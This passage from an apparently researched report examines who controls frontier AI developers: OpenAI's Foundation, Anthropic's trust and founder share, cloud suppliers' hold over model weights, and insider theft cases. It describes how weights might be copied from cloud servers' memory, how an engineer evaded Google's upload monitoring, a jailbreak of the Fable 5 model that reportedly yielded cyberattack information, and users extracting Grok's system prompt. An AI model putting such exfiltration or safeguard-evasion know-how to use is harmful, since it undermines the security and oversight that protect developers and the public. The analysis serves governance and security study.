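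California also required the Foundation to add a director who did not sit on the company's board. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical review of the first year, notes that the Foundation did so in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, by appointing the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. He and Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, are the only two of the Foundation's 11 directors who are not also on the company's board. They would need the votes of four of the other nine to win even a bare majority to replace that board, and those nine would be voting on their own seats.

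The Foundation would also lose a lot of money by stopping a profitable model. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) values the Foundation's shares at about $140 billion at the end of 2025, plus rights to more shares worth about $27 billion. The Foundation gave away about $41 million that year. If halting a release cut the share price by a tenth, the Foundation would lose about $14 billion, or more than 300 years of grants at that rate. A director could sincerely believe that this money would do more good than the delay.

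The rule about considering only the mission has a gap of the kind Hart's theory predicts. Suppose managers want to release a model on Tuesday, and the testers want another month. The lost sales count if this is a decision about the product schedule, but not if it is a safety decision. Whoever classifies the decision has much of the power over it, and managers will usually classify it first.

Hart himself signed the open letter from which Not For Private Gain takes its name, as did his fellow economics laureate Joseph Stiglitz and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. They wrote to the two attorneys general in April 2025, when OpenAI still planned to end the nonprofit's control and compensate it with shares. They objected that no payment could make up for losing control of a company that might build AGI. They also warned that the plan would remove the limits on investors' profits and leave the attorneys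 general with less power to enforce the mission. OpenAI revised the plan the following month and kept the nonprofit in control, but it still removed the limits on profits. OpenAI's *Our structure* describes the Foundation's stake as conventional equity, which rises in value along with everyone else's.

OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026 (Grinstein, 2026, *OpenAI confidentially files paperwork for IPO*). A separate document for investors listed the company's unusual structure as a risk, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Flags Microsoft as a ‘Risk Factor’ Ahead of Potential IPO*, though a spokesperson called this a standard legal disclosure. The structure is a risk to investors because the Foundation might use its powers.

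### Anthropic's trust and its founders' share

Anthropic, also a public benefit corporation, listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026. Its founders had set up a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, to choose some of its directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five members who have no financial stake in the company and whose influence over the board would grow with time. The trust owns one Class T share, which has no claim on profits. This share lets the trust elect four of the seven directors, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026).

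The trustees choose their successors by majority vote. They serve one-year terms, which they can renew indefinitely. Four of the five places are filled. In *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, Lichtenberg (2026) names the trustees as Neil "Buddy" Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, Richard Fontaine of a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs.

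Another single share, Class F, belongs to a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders. It has 50.1 per cent of the general shareholder vote, however many shares Anthropic issues, so it decides the other three board seats. The founders vote it by majority, so four people can direct it. If they can't reach a majority, its votes split in the same proportions as those of the ordinary Class A shares. The share lapses once the arrangement has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

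Lichtenberg's figures imply that the founders together own roughly a tenth of the company. They have promised to give away 80 per cent of their shares, which would leave them with about 2 per cent of the company but the same majority of the vote. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that chief executive Dario Amodei also votes the shares of two charities.

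Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document American companies file before selling shares to the public, calls this structure "novel". It warns buyers of Class A shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a shareholder vote.

The trust's power over management is less clear. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) describes an opaque body that can stop the company's decisions. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, points out that the filing gives trustees no authority over daily management or strategy. Both can be right, because the trust can elect directors who will stop a decision. But unlike OpenAI's safety committee, it can't block a release itself.

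Suppose the trust wants to dismiss the chief executive, but the three directors elected by the founders' share object. The trust then needs the votes of all four of its own directors, so the chief executive stays if even one of them sides with management. The trust could replace that director, but Zinner notes that one of its four seats carries an extra approval requirement, so it may not be able to fill all four as it likes.

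An empty board seat can weaken a trust's control as much as a disloyal director. Anthropic's trust had a majority of the board on paper, but *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, found that one of the trust's seats had been vacant since a director resigned in May 2026. That left three directors on each side in early October, and the charter then in force let the chief executive break ties unless he had a conflict of interest. He would presumably have had a conflict in a vote on his own job, but a tie wouldn't have removed him anyway. In a tied vote on a disputed release, he could have decided the outcome.

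The same charter entitled the trust to advance notice of certain actions, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. This provision covers the power to copy a model, which few governance documents mention. If managers wanted to hand the weights to another company, the trustees would hear about it in time to ask their directors to object, but the provision would not help against someone who copied the weights secretly.

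### Who can rewrite Anthropic's rules

When Anthropic announced the trust, it described three ways to change the trust's powers, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The trustees and stockholders could agree on a change. The trustees and directors could also agree on one until the trust gained its board majority. As a failsafe in case the trust went wrong, a large enough majority of stockholders could make a change without the trustees.

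That failsafe worried people who expected big investors to use it. Amazon and Google now hold Class N shares, which ordinarily have no vote (at OpenAI, Class N shares control the board). Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. Employees other than the founders receive Class E shares, which vote only on certain matters. The power to use the failsafe therefore seems to have passed from investors to insiders.

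In 2023 OpenAI's staff could defeat the board only by threatening to leave, whereas Anthropic's staff could vote if they sided with the founders against the trust. This may be an improvement, because a formal vote has rules and a result, and staff can win it without putting the company at risk. But it also means the trust is weakest in the kind of dispute that OpenAI's directors lost, where the chief executive and the staff were on the same side.

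Anthropic's arrangement for settling control in advance gained a second controlling party, the founders, within about three years. *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Weinberg and Pau, 2026) reported in August that the company's leaders would have extra votes for the first time, to protect them from outside shareholders. Weeks later the company asked its shareholders to approve the plan, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*.

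Anthropic has also planned for the founders' departure. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that once their share lapses, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which would slow a hostile takeover. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company from then on. For now, Anthropic uses an exemption for companies with a controlling shareholder to seat its president, Daniela Amodei, on the board's nominating committee. The trustees must notify that committee before they appoint a new trustee, so Amodei learns in advance who may soon be supervising her.

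### Founders and parent companies

Elsewhere, the controlling owner usually also runs the company. SpaceX has owned xAI, the developer of the Grok models, since February 2026. Before the merger, Musk held about 42 per cent of SpaceX's shares but 79 per cent of its votes. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg held about 13 per cent of the shares but about 61 per cent of the votes in 2025. Outside shareholders have repeatedly proposed giving each share one vote, but his votes have defeated the proposals.

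Such arrangements have become common. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41 per cent of American companies that listed in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10 per cent over the previous 45 years. Technology companies with this structure beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. But founders of promising companies can more easily demand control, so this doesn't prove that founder control makes companies better.

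Google DeepMind's managers do not own it. Google bought DeepMind, a London developer, in 2014 and promised to set up an ethics board, but never announced who sat on it. DeepMind's founders then spent years negotiating for more independence. One of their ideas was a legal structure like those nonprofits use, because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks, and in 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI team. Larry Page and Sergey Brin control Google's parent, Alphabet, with just over half of its votes.

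| Developer | Replace the chief executive | Block a release | Change the rules | Used against managers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Company board, which the Foundation appoints | Managers, the company board or the Foundation's safety committee | The two boards, within the terms agreed with two states | In 2023, but reversed within days; no public case since the restructuring |
| Anthropic | Board, most of which the trust elects | Managers or the board | Founders and employees, who can together overrule the trust | No public case |
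| xAI | Musk, through SpaceX | Musk | Musk | Owner and manager are the same person |
| Meta | Zuckerberg | Zuckerberg | Zuckerberg | Owner and manager are the same person |
| Google DeepMind | Google's management | Google's management | Alphabet's board, which Page and Brin can outvote | Yes, when Google refused it independence |

Google, an ordinary parent company, is the only party in this table to win a lasting victory over an AI developer's managers. It covered DeepMind's losses and supplied its computers, so leaving would have been expensive, and DeepMind's founders were seeking a new right rather than defending their jobs. OpenAI's directors had at least as clear a legal right in 2023, but Microsoft supplied the money and chips, and it sided against them. On this evidence, formal control works best when whoever holds it also supplies what the managers need. Neither Anthropic's trust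 nor OpenAI's Foundation supplies much of that.

### The case that money and staff wear a structure down

Many critics expect these safeguards to fail gradually. A developer needs ever more money for chips, and investors and staff with shares gain from growth. Each time the mission gets in the way, someone proposes a small exception with a sensible reason. If a safeguard has a one-in-ten chance of being removed each year, and nobody restores it, the chance that it is still in place after ten years is about 35 per cent. *OpenAI Report Card* argues that it was never realistic to expect OpenAI, with two nearly identical boards, to put its mission ahead of profit.

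OpenAI's history fits this account. It limited its investors' profits when it first took their money in 2019, then removed the limits in 2025.

*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* reports that in September 2023, when Anthropic was worth about $4 billion, it published a policy that committed it to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models. Employees compared the policy to the ropes that held Ulysses to the mast. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy, which no longer promises a pause regardless of what competitors do. According to Mowshowitz's account of the filing, the company will not slow down alone and expects to lose to its rivals unless it can automate much of its own AI research.

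The founders have enough votes that investors can't outvote them, but they still have a financial reason to care about the share price. At the offer price of $83, each founder's shares were worth about $20 billion. Their promise to give most of this away may weaken the personal motive, though wanting to give more to charity is also a reason to want a high price.

Appointments can also weaken a trust. Trustees who choose their own successors may come to prefer sensible, well-connected people who get on with management. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. Its members are also part-time outsiders who depend on managers for most of what they know, so they have what Aghion and Tirole call formal authority, but perhaps not much real authority.

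A defender can reply that financial interests have not always prevailed. OpenAI wanted to end its nonprofit's control but had to back down after two attorneys general investigated. When Anthropic announced its listing, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for the shares because of the company's public purpose. Investors still bought nearly $120 billion of them, even though Anthropic had told public buyers that their votes would rarely matter. Investors with so little voting power can't easily force a company to drop its mission, though they can sell their shares.

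Changing a rule doesn't necessarily weaken it. If a careful developer pauses while its rivals continue, a less careful one may end up with the most capable model. Anthropic could reasonably have learned this between 2023 and 2026, but a company giving in to commercial pressure would make the same argument.

Promises that a company can rewrite by itself seem to have the worst record. Anthropic could drop its promise to pause without asking any official, whereas OpenAI could not drop nonprofit control without facing two. That suggests a right lasts longer when an outsider with legal powers can defend it. Anthropic's trust falls between these cases. It is separate from the company, but outsiders can hardly defend its terms because, according to loops, its founding agreement was still unpublished in October 2026.

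### What would count as a real test

Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*, asks who gets to say no when a company's mission and business conflict. A refusal that did the business little harm wouldn't answer the question, since managers might have made it anyway. The test would need a finished, profitable model, a chief executive who wants to release it, and a rival that already sells something similar. OpenAI's safety committee or the directors chosen by Anthropic's trust would then have to block the release for months while the company lost customers.

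The response to the vote would matter more than the vote itself. The structure would have passed if the managers obeyed, most of the researchers stayed and the directors who refused kept their seats. It would have failed if the Foundation's overlapping directors replaced the committee, or if Anthropic's founders and employees voted to overrule the trust. A compromise, such as releasing the model to a few customers first, would be harder to judge because it might show either real influence or directors looking for a way out.

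Such a refusal may already have happened in private. Managers who expect the committee to say no will delay a model before anyone votes, and the public will see only a later release date. OpenAI and Anthropic could make these cases visible by publishing, after a year or so, a list of the releases their directors delayed or changed, along with what managers had proposed and how each director voted. If several years of these records showed no disagreement, outsiders could reasonably suspect that the managers were deciding.

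## What investors and cloud suppliers can force or prevent

Amazon and Google own more of Anthropic than its founders do, but they have no vote on who sits on its board. When the company listed in November 2026, Amazon held 14.6 per cent and Google 13.4 per cent, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Both rent Anthropic the computers that hold its weights, sell its models to their own customers and offer competing models. In its prospectus, Anthropic calls the resulting conflicts of interest "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate".

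### Where the weights are

AWS customers can use Claude in two ways. On Amazon Bedrock, AWS operates the whole service, so its machines must hold a copy of the weights. On the Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic operates the service and processes the data outside AWS's security boundary, according to Anthropic's *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS*. For workspaces created before 18 September 2026, Anthropic may run the model outside AWS altogether.

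The cloud company that sells a model isn't always the one that runs it. Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure also sell Claude, according to an Anthropic funding announcement from the Singaporean state investor GIC (2026). The way models are served suggests that they hold copies too if they run Claude themselves.

Anthropic also trains and serves Claude on rented machines, including more than a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips. AWS is its main training partner, so unreleased models are probably on Amazon's hardware before any Bedrock customer can use them.

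The table separates what the companies have documented about Claude on Bedrock from what one can only infer.

| Question | Likely answer | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the service? | AWS | Documented |
| Can Anthropic enter the account that holds the model? | No | Documented |
| Does AWS encrypt the stored weights? | Yes | Inferred from another developer's documentation |
| Can AWS's systems obtain the key? | Yes, whenever a server loads the model | Inferred |
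| Could AWS staff copy the weights from memory? | Perhaps a few administrators, unless the hardware prevents it | Inferred |
| Could AWS stop the model on Bedrock? | Yes | Inferred from its running the service |

### Keys and sealed hardware

The other developer is Poolside, whose models stay encrypted in storage on Bedrock. But chips can't practically compute with encrypted weights, so the system must decrypt them when it loads the model. A contract might make the developer the formal owner of the key, but AWS's servers still have to get it every time they restart.

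A cloud company's staff have different access depending on their jobs. A technician who removed a disk would have only encrypted files. An administrator of the software the model runs on might be able to copy the decrypted weights from memory. A network engineer could cut the connection but couldn't read any data. The company can require a second person to approve sensitive access, and it has a strong reason to, because customers would leave a cloud whose staff copied their data. The company can change such rules, though, so they restrain individual employees more than they restrain the company.

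Confidential computing, the hardware protection that keeps data unreadable to the machine's operator, could restrain the company too. When a machine starts, the chip measures the software it will run and signs the result with a key that the manufacturer built in. The developer's key server checks the signature and releases the decryption key only for software the developer has approved. The chip then decrypts the weights inside protected memory. If AWS altered the serving software to save the weights to disk, the measurement would change and the key server would withhold the decryption key.

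This protects the weights against copying and secret changes, but the cloud company can still shut down the model by turning off the machines. Someone with physical access might also find a flaw in the hardware. And the developer has to trust the manufacturer's signature, which is awkward with Trainium chips because Amazon both designs them and rents them out. AWS's separate accounts for each developer don't show whether it protects Claude's weights this way, because AWS may still have access to an account that Anthropic can't enter.

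### Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology

Microsoft owns machines that run OpenAI's models and has a legal right to use the models themselves. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the two companies announced that Microsoft's rights to models and products would last until 2032 and would include models developed after OpenAI reached AGI. Its rights to research, meaning the confidential methods behind the models, would end in 2030, or earlier if an expert panel confirmed that OpenAI had reached AGI. Research included models meant only for OpenAI's internal use, but not weights or the code for running models, so Microsoft's rights to those two would last until 2032.

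Microsoft and OpenAI revised their deal on 27 April 2026. OpenAI says that Microsoft keeps a non-exclusive licence to its models and products through 2032, and that OpenAI can now sell its products through any cloud provider. The products still go to Azure first, unless Microsoft cannot support what they need and chooses not to. *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, 2026) described another revision in July, but the main change it reported, the end of exclusivity, was already part of the April deal.

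Microsoft's exclusivity with OpenAI was under strain before Microsoft gave it up. Directions on Microsoft (2026) reports that Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and that OpenAI planned to buy two gigawatts of Trainium capacity. Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the Amazon deal but took no legal action. Microsoft did benefit from the April revision, which ended its revenue-share payments to OpenAI.

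The effect of declaring AGI now depends on how one reads a phrase in an April 2026 announcement by OpenAI and Microsoft. In February the companies had said that the definition of AGI and the process for declaring it were unchanged. In April they announced that OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of revenue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison (2026) took this to mean that the AGI clause was gone, and The Decoder reported the same. Strictly, the phrase covers only the payments. But Microsoft's licence to the models has a fixed end date, so a declaration probably wouldn't end it early. It is less clear what happened to the research rights, which in 2025 depended on the panel's decision.

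The licence makes Microsoft less dependent on OpenAI's goodwill. Microsoft offered jobs to OpenAI's staff during the crisis of 2023. In another such crisis, it could presumably keep running the existing models until 2032, but it would still need researchers to train new ones.

### Amazon's and Google's terms with Anthropic

Anthropic has published more of its contracts than OpenAI has, but they mostly concern money. Rijo lists the 33 exhibits to Anthropic's stock market filing. They include a chip lease and five financing agreements with Amazon, Google and the chip company Broadcom, but no contract for cloud services. So it isn't public whether Amazon or Google could keep serving Claude after a break with Anthropic, as Microsoft probably could with OpenAI's models.

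The financing gives both investors some influence without votes. Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, which Anthropic has blacked out. Google can't use these targets to order the release of a model, but they make a delay more expensive. Amazon holds notes that would raise its stake to 23.6 per cent if it converted them all, but a 12 per cent cap limits conversion, and Amazon chose not to waive it for the listing. More shares would bring Amazon more of the income but no votes, because, according to Anthropic, the non-voting shares generally gain a vote only when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer.

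Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic must spend at least about $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the computers. Customers who bought through cloud marketplaces provided about 44 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, up from 11 per cent in 2023. The prospectus warns that the cloud companies can see prices and terms on their platforms, and that in a shortage they might put their own needs first, or those of competitors they have invested in.

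Anthropic also has some power over its cloud suppliers, because it decides whether to supply its next model and on what terms. For certain models on Bedrock, AWS even requires customers to let it share their data with the model's developer.

### Amazon's warning about Fable 5

In June 2026, Amazon reportedly influenced access to an Anthropic model by contacting American officials, without using its shares or its servers. Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos 5 model for general use, on 9 June. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon called officials on 11 June about a jailbreak, a way of getting past the model's safeguards. The Next Web's *Amazon’s CEO reportedly triggered the government crackdown* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the Treasury secretary that researchers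 had used Fable 5 to obtain information for cyberattacks. An export order followed on 12 June and led Anthropic to shut down both models.

The government considered the jailbreak a national security threat. An official told Axios that other models did not pose the same threat because they fell short of the standard Mythos had set. A source familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and said there would have been no order if the company had fixed the problem or paused access. Tom's Hardware reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak. Fortune (2026) cites a Semafor report that officials suspected a group with links to China had already used it.

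Anthropic's officials replied that the method was fairly simple, worked on other models and revealed no flaw in Fable 5's safety systems. A source at the company said the government had known about the release in advance and hadn't objected. The source also said the government gave no details of the threat when it demanded a shutdown. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. She thought the researchers had asked only what ordinary defenders would ask, and that the government's response was "way out of line" with the findings.

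Both sides could be partly right, since a simple method may work on many models but do more harm with a stronger one. A fair test would be to ask several models Amazon's questions and have security experts compare the answers without knowing which model gave them. The safeguards Anthropic later added don't show how serious the problem was, because Anthropic needed its product back whether or not the problem was serious.

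Amazon's motive is also uncertain. It stood to lose sales on Bedrock and some of the value of its stake, but it also sells competing models. It may only have been responding to a government request. Fortune notes that Politico's source said the government had asked Amazon for feedback, and Amazon's statement said governments often seek its advice on security risks. At least five other companies also called officials, so Amazon's call may not have been decisive. Amazon could probably have stopped Fable 5 on Bedrock by itself, but its warning contributed to a shutdown on every cloud and on Anthropic's own website.

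### Whose outside option is stronger

In the earlier bargaining example, each side gets its outside option plus half of what is left of 100 after both outside options are subtracted. That example left out second cloud suppliers, long contracts and chip shortages. Each row in the table below keeps the changes from the row above, and all the figures are invented.

| Situation | Developer's outside option | Cloud company's outside option | Developer gets | Cloud company gets |
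|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 50 | 0 | 75 | 25 |
| Other customers want the chips | 50 | 30 | 60 | 40 |
| Developer can also use a second cloud | 65 | 30 | 67.5 | 32.5 |
| Developer owes this cloud 15 even if it leaves | 50 | 45 | 52.5 | 47.5 |
| Chips become scarce everywhere | 5 | 45 | 30 | 70 |

A second cloud supplier strengthens the developer's position, but a promise to pay regardless of use can weaken it by more. Anthropic has made such promises to Google, Amazon and Microsoft. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) notes that Anthropic can end each of these contracts if the supplier commits a material breach and doesn't fix it.

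Having several suppliers gives a developer an alternative only if one of them has spare capacity. In early 2026 Anthropic planned for tenfold annual growth and saw eightyfold, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). It had to limit customers' use, and it rented an entire data centre, Colossus 1, from its competitor SpaceX.

SpaceX has unusual power over Anthropic as a result. According to SpaceX's stock market filing, Anthropic keeps ownership of its models, but either company can end the deal with 90 days' notice. The Standard's *Musk says SpaceX agreed only six month Colossus AI lease to Anthropic* reports that Musk described the deal as a 180-day lease, after which the notice period applies. He also wrote that SpaceX could "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity, but Fortune (2026) did not find that condition in the formal press release. SpaceX hardly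 needs the condition, since it can give notice without proving harm.

*Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) calculates that SpaceX could give notice to end one of its agreements with Anthropic from January 2027 and a second from March. At full delivery, the two agreements would cost about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year. Anthropic expects to spend about $45.8 billion on its longer-term commitments in the year to September 2027, so it would struggle to replace SpaceX quickly.

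New data centres will help later. Cape Fear Advisors count $213.8 billion of planned capacity that either side may be able to cancel or that depends on a supplier's financing, buildings or permits. Only $4.3 billion of it falls before October 2027. Even chips outside the big clouds may belong to someone else. An Anthropic subsidiary leases equipment from Broadcom and can pay the rent with up to $42 billion of notes. New notes carry 9 per cent interest, rising to 13 per cent during what the contract calls a "Breach Period".

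Suppliers would also lose from a break. Amazon's shares in Anthropic were worth about $161 billion at the offer price, so a 10 per cent fall would cost Amazon about $16 billion, not counting any lost rent. Microsoft depends on OpenAI for around 70 per cent of its AI revenue, according to an analysis of its filings described in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026). It is trying to reduce that dependence, and released more models of its own in November, according to *Microsoft rolls out new first-party models and updates to agentic AI* (Dotson, 2026).

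For the next year or so, cloud suppliers probably have more bargaining power than Anthropic over new capacity. They have less power to make Anthropic change or withdraw an existing model, because it can run Claude elsewhere, at least on a smaller scale. OpenAI is less bound to Microsoft than it was in 2023, though it has promised to spend $250 billion on Azure and about $300 billion with Oracle. AIStockWire could not find cancellation terms for most of OpenAI's contracts.

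### The contract terms that would settle it

The cloud-services contracts would settle most of the remaining questions. The clauses on suspension matter most, because a supplier that can suspend service at once for a suspected security risk has far more power than one that must give a year's notice. A clause on shortages would show whether Amazon can move chips from Claude to its own models.

Contracts should specify who can release the decryption keys, who can approve access to the machines, whether the developer can inspect the access logs, and what happens to the weights when a deal ends. A duty to delete the weights is easier to rely on if an outside auditor checks the machines. Microsoft's licence would need to show whether OpenAI must deliver the weights of every new model, whether Microsoft may train them further, and whether it must stop using them after 2032.

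The Fable 5 episode raises the question of whether Amazon, if it finds a dangerous flaw in Claude, must tell Anthropic before it tells the government. An ordinary hosting contract might not cover this. A duty to tell Anthropic first would give the company time to fix the flaw, but an exception for urgent threats would leave Amazon to decide what counts as urgent.

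## What employees, contractors and AI agents inside a developer can take or change

A contract can bind Amazon or Microsoft, but the machines are used by employees, contractors and, increasingly, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools). An insider can take secrets, alter a model that others use, or misuse access granted for another purpose. These acts need different permissions, so an engineer who can download chip designs may be unable to edit a chatbot's instructions, and someone who can edit the instructions may not have access to the model's weights.

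### Linwei Ding and Google's chip designs

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 as a software engineer working on its AI data centres. His job authorised him to see confidential material about the hardware, the software and the models that ran on them. The US Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (2024), alleges that he began uploading files to a personal account on 21 May 2022 and had uploaded more than 500 by May 2023.

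The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* reports that the material covered Google's own AI chips, its graphics chip systems, its network cards and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. Prosecutors counted 105 of the documents as trade secrets, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*. None of the charges concerned model weights. Ding could not have run Google's models with these files, but he told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

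Google had most of the usual safeguards. It required two-factor logins, monitored and logged data transfers, and limited network access for staff travelling in China. Ding avoided immediate detection partly by copying text into a notes application and saving the notes as PDFs before uploading them. He spent five months in China raising money for a start-up while still employed at Google. According to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, he let a colleague scan his badge at a Google building in December 2023 while he was in China.

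Google noticed a new batch of uploads that month. Ding told an investigator that he wanted evidence of his work and had no plans to leave, and he signed a statement saying he had deleted everything. The earlier files were still in his account, and he downloaded them to his own computer after signing. Google locked his laptop and searched his network history only after it learned, on 29 December, that he had appeared at a Beijing investor conference as chief executive of his own company. It then found the first uploads, 19 months after they began. Google had records of his transfers, but nobody had a reason to examine them closely. The FBI carried out a search on 6 January 2024, the day before his one-way flight to Beijing.

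In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The theft convictions stood. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. It still went undetected for a year and a half, so a more organised thief might have been considerably more successful.

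Ding faced up to ten years on each remaining count. The judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller (2026), *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. The Justice Department has appealed to have the espionage convictions reinstated, and Ding has appealed his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

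On 19 October 2026 the State Department sanctioned Ding's company, Shanghai Zhisuan, the start-up programme MiraclePlus and three entities linked to MiraclePlus. IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026) reports that MiraclePlus had provided seed money for a stake in Zhisuan. Americans may no longer invest in the five or buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry expressed "firm opposition" and denied that China's progress in AI had anything to do with theft.

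Sanctions make it harder to earn money from the documents, but cannot bring them back. They also reach investors whom an American court could not easily punish. They will probably have little effect on a company that never wanted American money.

### Xuechen Li and xAI's code

Xuechen Li joined xAI in February 2024 as one of its first twenty or so engineers. The company sued him in August 2025, alleging that he had copied secrets about its Grok models to his own storage on 25 July, three days before he resigned to join OpenAI. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reports that the allegations covered xAI's "entire code base". Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports that xAI also alleges he admitted the theft. Li has denied wrongdoing.

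xAI says Li worked on parts of its whole technology stack. PPC Land's *xAI sues former engineer for allegedly stealing ChatGPT beating technology* reports that he had also sold about $7 million of xAI shares that week, and that xAI had helped with the last sale because it hoped to keep him. His access to this technology had made him valuable to xAI, as Rajan and Zingales would predict. Shares can tie such a person to a company, but less strongly once the company lets them sell.

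The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025), issued within six weeks of the alleged copying, required Li to surrender his devices, accounts and passwords for examination. It also barred him from working on generative AI for OpenAI or any other competitor until xAI had confirmed the deletion of its files. Li could object to handing things over if doing so might incriminate him, but the work ban applied either way. The order was powerful because he lived in the United States and wanted a job with a company under the court's jurisdiction.

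xAI had less success against OpenAI itself. In June 2026 Judge Rita Lin dismissed that case for good, as Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) reports. She found nothing to show that OpenAI had induced Li to reveal secrets, and she said that asking applicants about their past work was routine. OpenAI says Li never worked there and that it never acquired xAI's secrets.

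Even a developer with a stronger case would struggle to prove that a rival had used its code. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* argues that telling whether stolen code contributed to a model's abilities may require deep access to the rival's systems, training data and development history. It is easier for a court to stop a named engineer from working than to separate a secret from another company's model.

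### The recording device at OpenAI

An insider could record secrets that are never written down. In October 2026, federal prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations (US Department of Justice, *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI*, 2026). The charge is unproven and carries up to five years in prison.

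Constantin (2026) reports in *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US* that OpenAI found the device on 30 September behind a television in an executive conference room. Prosecutors allege that a second turned up five days later in an unattended bag. According to the complaint, the engineer was not authorised to enter the room, where executives discussed confidential technical and strategic matters. OpenAI says that nobody took model weights, source code or customer data. The device's contents were encrypted, and by mid-October the authorities had not said what it had captured.

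Prosecutors later wrote that the defendant seemed to have considerable support from a foreign government. They said a Saudi military official had paid for his wife and son to leave the country the day after his arrest (Ortutay and Marcelo, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room*). His lawyers responded that he had booked a family trip for his paternity leave more than two weeks before the alleged installation, and that he was weeks away from American citizenship. A judge refused to release him before trial.

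Even if the charge is true, a recording of such a meeting wouldn't let anyone run or copy a model. It might reveal how the company protects its weights, which could help someone steal them, or when it plans to release its next model, which could help a competitor.

### Two unauthorised changes to Grok

Altering a product can take much less access than stealing its weights. A chatbot has a system prompt, standing instructions that the software adds to every conversation. Whoever edits it changes the answers every user gets within minutes, without retraining the model.

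In February 2025, users who asked Grok to show its instructions found one to ignore sources that said Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said an employee had made the change without asking anyone, and the company reversed it.

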